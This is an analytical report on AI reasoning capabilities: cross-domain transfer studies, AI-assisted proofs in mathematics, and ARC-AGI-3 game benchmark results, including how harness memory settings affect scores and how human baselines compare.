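*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. It doesn't list memory or planning as separate causes, although both could contribute to the ones it does list.

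The time horizon can't settle the matter, because it depends only on which tasks an agent completed. Take the agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, never repairs a mistake and has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. Each of these changes would let it do jobs about twice as long:

| Change | Ability that improved |
|---|---|
| It makes half as many slips | Reliability |
| It notices and repairs half of its slips | Recovery from errors |
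| It finds plans with half as many steps | Planning |
| Half of its slips came from lost information, and better notes prevent them | Memory |

The testing software can also change the result. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old software and 78 minutes with the new software.

Reliability may account for much of the growth. Models can differ greatly in how reliably they execute steps even when planning and long-term memory play no part. The adding task of Sinha and colleagues required no planning and kept the dictionary in the context window, yet GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But METR's tasks also require an agent to work out what to do and keep track of what it has tried, so this result isn't enough to estimate what share of the growth is due to reliability. To estimate that, researchers would have to run older and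 newer models on the same tasks in the same harness, with and without an expert's plan and a complete set of notes.

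## Whether reasoning skill transfers between domains

Planning an office move involves leases, electrical loads and insurance, and current models can reason about all three. People call this cross-domain reasoning, a phrase that covers three different things. A system may do well in both law and chemistry because its developer trained it on both. It may use a skill it learned from law, such as looking for exceptions to a rule, to solve problems in chemistry. Or it may combine a legal fact with a chemical one, for example to work out whether a lease allows the tenant to store a certain solvent.

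Transfer means that learning in one domain improves performance in another, as when legal skill helps a system with chemistry. Doing well in both subjects doesn't establish transfer, because a system trained on both may have learned each separately. In that case, leaving out the legal training would not have made its chemistry any worse. Similarly, a system that uses a legal fact and a chemical fact to judge a solvent may have learned each from texts in its own field.

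How quickly AI could become general depends partly on how much reasoning skill transfers between domains. If skill in mathematics and code carries over to law and medicine, developers could improve legal and medical reasoning without a reliable way to mark answers in those subjects. If it doesn't, every subject needs its own training, and AI may improve more slowly in subjects without clear answers.

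### Measuring transfer

A simple transfer ratio is

transfer ratio = gain in the untrained domain / gain in the trained domain

Suppose a developer trains a model only on contract law. Its score on contracts rises from 50% to 70%, and its score on building regulations rises from 40% to 45%. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 5/20 = 0.25. If the score on building regulations had fallen to 36%, the ratio would be −4/20 = −0.2, which is negative transfer.

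The ratio can mislead when the gain in the trained domain is small. If the score on contracts had risen by only one point, the same five-point gain on building regulations would give a ratio of 5. The ratio also depends on whether gains are measured in points or relative to the starting score. A rise from 5% to 10% on building regulations is a gain of five points, or 100% of the starting score, while the score on contracts rose by 40% of its starting value. The ratio is 0.25 in points and 2.5 in relative terms.

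Even a reliable ratio doesn't show what transferred. Training on contracts might only have taught the model to put its answer where the marking program looks for it, which would raise its score in every subject.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models that did well at mathematics. Most failed to carry their gains over to other fields. Because these models differed in size, design and training data, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights.

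They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. The researchers kept only the solutions with the right answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
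|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Conversation, instructions and facts, average of four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved in every row. It gained 20.8 points on the science, programming, medicine and planning tests together and 26.2 in mathematics, a transfer ratio of 0.80. The copy trained by imitation had a ratio of 0.69.

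Most of this apparent transfer comes from the planning test, ACPBench. Without it, the ratios fall to 0.36 for reinforcement learning and 0.04 for imitation. Both trained copies of the model gained more than 50 points on ACPBench, far more than on any other test outside mathematics. A possible reason is that the original model often failed to answer in the required form, which any training on questions and answers would have fixed. The 0.36 ratio for reinforcement learning is still good evidence that something useful carried over from mathematics, especially to programming.

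Huan and colleagues use a transferability index based on relative gains, which makes the problem worse. A third copy, which imitated solutions from the larger model's non-reasoning mode, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks. The copy that learned by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6, although it scored higher on three of the four tests. The third copy's index is so high because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small for that copy.

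The first imitating copy got much worse on tests of conversation, instructions and facts. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score for recognising invented facts fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The latter score is so low that it may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its scores on all four tests.

To find out why, Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted each copy's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation, on a scale with no natural unit. But on conversation, instructions and facts, where the difference in performance was largest, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so they can't be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation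 did, mainly affecting logical words such as "but" and "so".

The experiment changed two things at once. One copy learned from rewards and from its own text, while the other learned from a different model's text. The advantage may therefore come from the source of the text rather than from the rewards. Researchers who use self-distillation to limit forgetting would expect this.

### Training in six domains

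In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from six domains. They trained copies of Qwen2.5, an older open model, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain, and tested every copy in all six. The pattern of results was much the same for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

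| Domain | Example of a task | Gain from training in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem | Clear, mainly on easier tests |
| Code | Write a program that passes a set of tests | Clear, mainly on easier tests |
| Science | Answer a graduate-level question | Clear |
| Logic | Work out who lives in which house from a list of clues | Little |
| Simulation | Predict a program's output without running it | Little |
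| Tables | Answer a question from a financial table | Little |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's original training included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Practice in another domain could then bring out what the model had already learned. The original training included far less of the other three domains, so the model had to learn them directly.

If that explanation is right, some of the apparent transfer may not be transfer of reasoning skill. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the training rewarded random or wrong answers. A higher mathematics score after training on logic puzzles might therefore have nothing to do with logic. A useful control would be to train a copy of the model on the same puzzles with random rewards. If the copy improved just as much at mathematics, then training on the puzzles gave the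 original model no logic skill that transferred. Other model families respond much less to random rewards, so experiments with Qwen alone are a weak basis for general conclusions.

Repeated attempts can help to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

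1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the fully trained Guru model when each had 64 attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made solutions the original model could already produce more likely. On the logic puzzles about houses, the trained models kept their lead, so they seem to have learned something new. Cheng and colleagues caution that success rates over many attempts also depend on how much randomness the testers allow in the answers.

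Training on harder problems in one domain can also reduce the benefit to others. When the researchers replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Of the scores on two tests with tables, one rose and the other fell.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on the tested domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained the same 3,000 problems from that domain plus 15,000 others, so this mainly shows that the domains didn't interfere. A 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on the whole collection averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best competing model. Its biggest lead was on the puzzles about houses, where it scored 39.4% and no competitor scored more than 1%.

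The advantage was much smaller outside the six trained domains. On two general tests, the smaller Guru model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, slightly below a competitor's 39.6% and 19.8%. The larger Guru model tied with its best competitor on one test and led on the other. Broad training clearly improved reasoning across the trained domains, but there is less evidence that it produced a skill that works in any domain.

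### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Another way to test for transfer is to change a rule and keep everything else the same. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 65 = 92. In base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten, the answer is 103. Someone who has only memorised sums can't adapt to this change, because it requires understanding how carrying works.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an artificial task of this kind to control exactly what a model was trained on. Each problem applies two rules in turn to a short string of letters. One rule replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The table applies them to the word DESK.

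| Rules | After the first rule | Answer | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, replace | QRFX | DESK | Yes |
| Replace, move | QRFX | RFXQ | Yes |
| Move, replace | ESKD | RFXQ | Yes |
| Move, move | ESKD | SKDE | No |

The models solved every problem with a familiar combination. With the new one, they produced a fully correct solution only 0.01% of the time, although they had practised the moving rule in other combinations. They usually got the intermediate step right and then finished as if the problem were of a familiar type. Given DESK, for example, they would correctly write ESKD and then replace the letters to get RFXQ.

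In another version, the models practised the two rules in one order only and then had to use the opposite order. All their answers were right even though all their written steps were wrong, because either order gives the same answer and the models could repeat the steps they knew. The models also failed when the strings were one letter shorter or longer than in training, often adding or dropping letters to restore the familiar length.

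Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "mirage" that imitates patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form reads

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small term for limited data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it only limits how bad the results can get and doesn't show that they must get worse. When every test problem uses a combination absent from the training data, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. Since no error can exceed B, the limit then rules nothing out.

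The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, but they may not represent large models. Most of them used models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, trained only on these strings. The training data covered two rules and three ways to combine them, which gave the models little from which to learn that any rule can follow any other. A large language model's training data contains many examples of doing something twice. The small models also learned the new combination quickly when problems using it made up only 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of dependence on training data, but it also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

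To answer the objection about size, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the task and found similar declines. This supports their case, but fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself damage a model's abilities. Huan and colleagues found that imitation training made another version of Qwen3-14B worse at following instructions. A better test for a large model would be to describe the new rule in words without changing the model's weights.

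The renamed planning problems came close to that because the prompt contained all the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on them as on the originals, but renaming left the structure of the problems unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure how different a test is from a commercial model's training data.

### Agents in unseen games

Games allow a more practical test, because a developer can train an agent on some games and test it on others. A wide range of skills is not enough to show transfer. Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with a single set of weights, but mainly because its 604 training tasks covered these activities. To learn a new task, it needed further training on demonstrations. Its earlier training helped with some new tasks but not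 with an Atari boxing game.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, comes closer to testing transfer. The agent uses Google's Gemini model to follow instructions in three-dimensional games, taking the screen image as input and acting through a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it in two games it had not been trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft, and it completed more tasks in them than its predecessor, SIMA 1. DeepMind also tested it in worlds that another Google model, Genie 3, had just generated.

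SIMA 2 had not practised in these games, but Gemini's training data almost certainly included text about Minecraft. The agent might have got from text the fact that a pickaxe breaks stone, and need only the ability to move and click that it learned in other games. That would still be useful transfer, but narrower than learning how games work in general. A world generated by Genie 3 can't have appeared in the training data, although it contains familiar objects such as trees and doors. To measure the contribution of practice, researchers could train agents built on the same Gemini model on different numbers of games, then compare them in a new one. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test because they come without instructions.

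### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results in mathematics that experts had sought for decades. The table shows how far each of these claims, and one from physics, had been checked by early December.

| Result | Claim | Machine check | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, 8 September | The equations for smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time | OpenAI published a formal proof | Mathematicians told NPR they believed the proof but had learned little from it |
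| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | All the zeros that matter of a certain function lie on one line | Several programs accepted the proof | Mathematicians repeated the checks but were still working to understand the argument |
| VP and VNP, 23 November | Two classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty | Anthropic and OpenAI each published a formal proof | No confirmation reported |
| Quantum gravity, late November | A theory of gravity can take a quantum form | None | Unverified and disputed |

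*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by an unreleased internal system. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

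Mathematicians were already close to a solution, and OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that two of them had solved a related problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said of the 166-page manuscript that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", but he expected it to become useful after serious rewriting.

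The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of 1/2. The zeros are the inputs that make the function equal zero, and mathematicians care about them because they determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he developed with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions.

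The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Their statement rests on four checks:

1. Experts had already examined Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar, easier one.
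4. Several checkers, including Lean's official one, accepted the exported proof.

Each checker relies on a kernel, a small program that applies basic logical rules to every step. Programmers have written kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). It was also one of the two programs that compared the statements. But Lean's official kernel and one written independently in Rust also accepted the proof, so the result doesn't depend on Claude checking its own work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

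Acceptance by mathematicians will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay institute will consider awarding the prize only after formal publication, at least two more years and general acceptance. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. By then, researchers had produced a version of about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had begun writing explanations for other mathematicians.

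A machine check can confirm a proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the intended claim. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP, this comparison "was judged only by AI readers". That proof may well be right, but on the published evidence it was less secure than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had examined long before.

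### Depth without a measure of breadth

These results show great depth in mathematics, but by themselves they are little evidence of reasoning skill in other domains. Mathematics has the large written record and, with Lean, the exact feedback that reasoning models need. Kirgis and colleagues set agents to open-ended research, where they had no such feedback on whether a research design was sensible, and both of the agents' papers failed review.

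The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combines a great deal of knowledge. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it drew on the full power of modern work in several branches of number theory. Levent Alpöge said he had set the direction and Claude had proposed a crucial chain of steps. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. It is impressive that a system can bring together more of a field than its human partner, but the branches it joined all belong to mathematics and may all have been in its training data.

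A more direct hint of breadth comes from physics, where Nathaniel Craig worked with GPT-6 Astra on how to define the Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces, on a grid of points. Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof, parts of which they formalised in Lean. But the hard part Astra handled was again a mathematical proof, and Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The quantum gravity paper, also written with Astra, would be a bigger step outside mathematics if it held up.

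None of this is enough to calculate a transfer ratio. To do that, a company would have to test a model on law, medicine or planning an office move before and after training it in mathematics, then compare its gains with those of a copy given the same amount of training in something else.

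## ARC-AGI-3, a test that needs memory, planning and reasoning together

Tests of law, medicine or mathematics favour models that have read a lot about those subjects. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to leave such knowledge out. It consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Later levels build on earlier ones, so the player also has to remember these discoveries and use them to plan.

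### How the games work

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so slow thinking is no disadvantage. People see the grid as a picture, while the models receive it as text.

The foundation's developers built the games by hand. The rules in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper allow a game to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but not on letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". The developers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

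Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its competition. These 110 are harder than the public games and mostly use different mechanics.

An invented example shows how one game can require all three abilities. In level 2, the player finds that clicking a bar rotates it. In level 3, the player finds that a bar lying flat works as a bridge. Level 4 has a wide gap and three bars that block each other. The player has to remember both rules, infer that several bars can form one bridge, and work out which to turn first.

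### The human baseline and the score

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions an agent needs. For one level it is

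S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle. People who gave up don't count towards it.

If the baseline for the level with the three bars is 20 actions, an agent that takes 32 scores (20/32)², or 39%. An agent that takes 40 scores 25%, because squaring penalises trial and error heavily. The foundation normally stops an agent after five times the human baseline, here 100 actions, when it could earn only 4%. The paper calls the effect of this limit negligible, which is true for the level itself, but an agent that runs out of actions also loses its chance at the later levels.

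Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

E = min(C, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n))

Levels the agent didn't complete score zero. C is the completed levels' share of the total weight, so unusual efficiency on some levels can't make up for failing to complete others. With six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the 39% on level 4 adds 0.39 × 4/21, or about 7 points out of 100, to the game's score. An agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%.

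OpenAI estimates that the average human tester also scored 48% on the public games. Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's figure is more plausible because it comes from the official gameplay logs and includes people who got stuck.

### Why early models failed

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, under the foundation's revised baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Against that stricter baseline, the model scored 0.25%.

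The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded runs to explain these results and describes three ways the models failed.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it could help solve the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. The solution was to turn the container the right way and then use the paint to copy a pattern. Opus never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

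Models also mistook a game for one in their training data. GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea.

Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding the game. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept a version of that theory and never recovered. Similarly, in the office move, the first delivery might go smoothly only because the lift happened to be free, and the agent might conclude that nobody needs to reserve it.

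Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a false one, whereas GPT-5.5 usually had trouble settling on any. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the runs with written solutions, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode, because its reasoning isn't visible in the standard test. ARC Prize didn't report how often each kind of failure occurred, but the examples suggest that planning was seldom the first problem, since the models rarely had the right rules to plan with.

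Perception may be another obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that it matters more in these games than planning does. The foundation disagrees because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and zero without it, even though the grids had the same format both times. But the harness let the model process its records with Python code, which may also have made the grids easier to interpret, so the experiment doesn't rule perception out.

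### The jump to 30%

Scores rose quickly in the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Anthropic's Fable models about 20%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Opus 5. The model also completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

The foundation attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives another possible explanation, that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public and could have trained it on similar games.

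Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for that explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

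### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI suspected that the standard harness was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back by discarding its reasoning after each action.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. People need about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the game vc33. By the end of such a level, the history would no longer include the start of the level or the earlier levels that had introduced the rules.

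OpenAI changed both settings, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of deleting old messages.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% | About six times as many |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | Baseline |

The token savings are consistent with OpenAI's explanation that the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each action. They also cast doubt on part of the earlier failure analysis. If GPT-5.5 kept changing its interpretation of a game, one reason may have been that it no longer had access to its earlier reasoning.

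OpenAI describes improvements from both changes but publishes only the combined score, so the contribution of each is unknown. Separating their effects would take two more runs, one with retained reasoning alone and one with compaction alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The 38.3% result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, a claim The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributed to OpenAI.

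### GPT-6 Astra with and without its own context handling

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two setups. The foundation's standard harness relies on the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
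|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

How the software handles memory matters a great deal in these games. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning effort than with the standard harness at the highest. Reasoning effort made a large difference only with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can use the extra effort to work them out again. On the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

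The 99.9% is the best of six adapter scores. Those scores don't rise steadily with effort, so the differences among them probably mean little. More strangely, with the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This is possibly because, without a hidden reasoning stage, the model puts more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, more of the thinking would be in the hidden reasoning, which the harness throws away. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and nobody has tested this idea.

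As in July, both settings changed at once, so the table can't show whether retained reasoning or compaction raised the scores. But in the bottom row, where there should be little hidden reasoning to retain, the score still rose by 61.5 points. Compaction, or a longer record of the game, may therefore account for much of the gain, at least when the model does little reasoning.

Better memory handling was not enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3% on easier games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the model had improved too, whether through better reasoning, better notes or more practice with similar games.

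### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

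This is a strong result, because the agent had to learn the rules within the same action count. But some features of the comparison favour the model. Only actions in the game count, so a model can write thousands of tokens before each move without lowering its score. People had at most 30 minutes and no scratch pad. They earned a $5 bonus for solving a game but nothing extra for using fewer actions, although some did replay levels to be more efficient. The models weren't told about the scoring either.

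Human testers cost far less than Astra. The foundation paid them about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each.

### The notation Astra invented

Astra kept notes in a compact code that it invented as it played. In s5i5, a game about extending and rotating coloured bars, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number attached to each verb is a colour, so the note records an ordered plan for the bars of colours 8 and 10. Another note linked each control to the position of its button on the grid. In the game wa30, a note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

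These notes store facts outside the weights, describe the state of the world and set out a sequence of actions, functions that earlier sections treated separately. ARC Prize had seen other models write in a similar way but found Astra's notes more precise and dense. No one has tested how much the shorthand contributes. Researchers could have Astra keep its notes in ordinary sentences and see whether its score falls.

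When Astra could also run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote software for individual games. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first built a program that found routes, then added one for fighting and one for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game. Together, these programs are a working world model made of code. Astra had to discover the rules before it could write them down, unlike the models in the planning tests, which received the rules in the prompt.

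### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize originally wanted no harness beyond a short, identical prompt. It feared that designers would build their own knowledge of the games into a harness, so that the score would measure their intelligence instead of the model's. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites the Duke harness, which raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on the variant of tr87 but left it at zero on bp35. These results show that the harness helped unevenly, but they are weaker evidence that harnesses fail on unseen games, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games that the paper says the designers worked with.

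OpenAI objects that the standard harness tests a model under conditions it wasn't made for. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a task, and any developer can turn on the same settings. Chollet largely accepted this in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to all users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make the comparison unequal, but thought this acceptable if the foundation reported the settings and costs.

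The comparison with people is a good argument for the adapter. Human testers had no notes, but they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. A test that erases a model's reasoning after every move measures how well the model copes with an unusual handicap. The foundation had also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually be built into the companies' own systems, as written reasoning was. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction.

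The argument for the standard harness is that it gives every model the same conditions. It also tests a useful skill, judging which facts the agent will need later. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should manage with the standard harness, and now publishes both results.

Chollet's distinction between general settings and software built for the benchmark is sensible, but outsiders can't always check which one produced a result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's general-purpose harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The company measured this itself, presumably on the public games, and the foundation never accepts scores on those games as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

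### Results since September

By late November, models from all three leading companies had come close to the maximum. The first column of scores comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the second from Faisal (2026), a news article in *ARC Prize 2026*. The article says that OpenAI's and Google's higher scores required a provider adapter.

| Model | Score in ARC Prize's results | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
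| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

If Faisal's figures are right, the choice of harness changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the first column and Fable 5.2 in the second. The gaps in the first column are now too small to tell the best models apart.

Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier puzzles with fixed grids, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. Evidently, a model that can infer a rule from examples may still fail when it has to find the examples by acting. The harness may explain part of the difference, but ARC Prize's list of results doesn't separate its effect from the model's.

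Specially built systems can do much better, even on limited hardware. In the foundation's 2026 competition, where entries run offline on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, though no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Its June entry used an open model with 27 billion weights that wrote Python code to examine the board. ARC Prize notes that this entry also deleted its oldest messages, but the code kept the state of the game in variables. This made losing the messages less damaging.

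### The limits that ARC Prize sets on the result

The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone and says it met the challenge that ARC-AGI-3 had set. It doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, and had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. Its main reservation is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal, though the player may have to discover it. Outside such games, an internet provider may answer the same request differently on different days, and the office manager may change her mind about what she wants.

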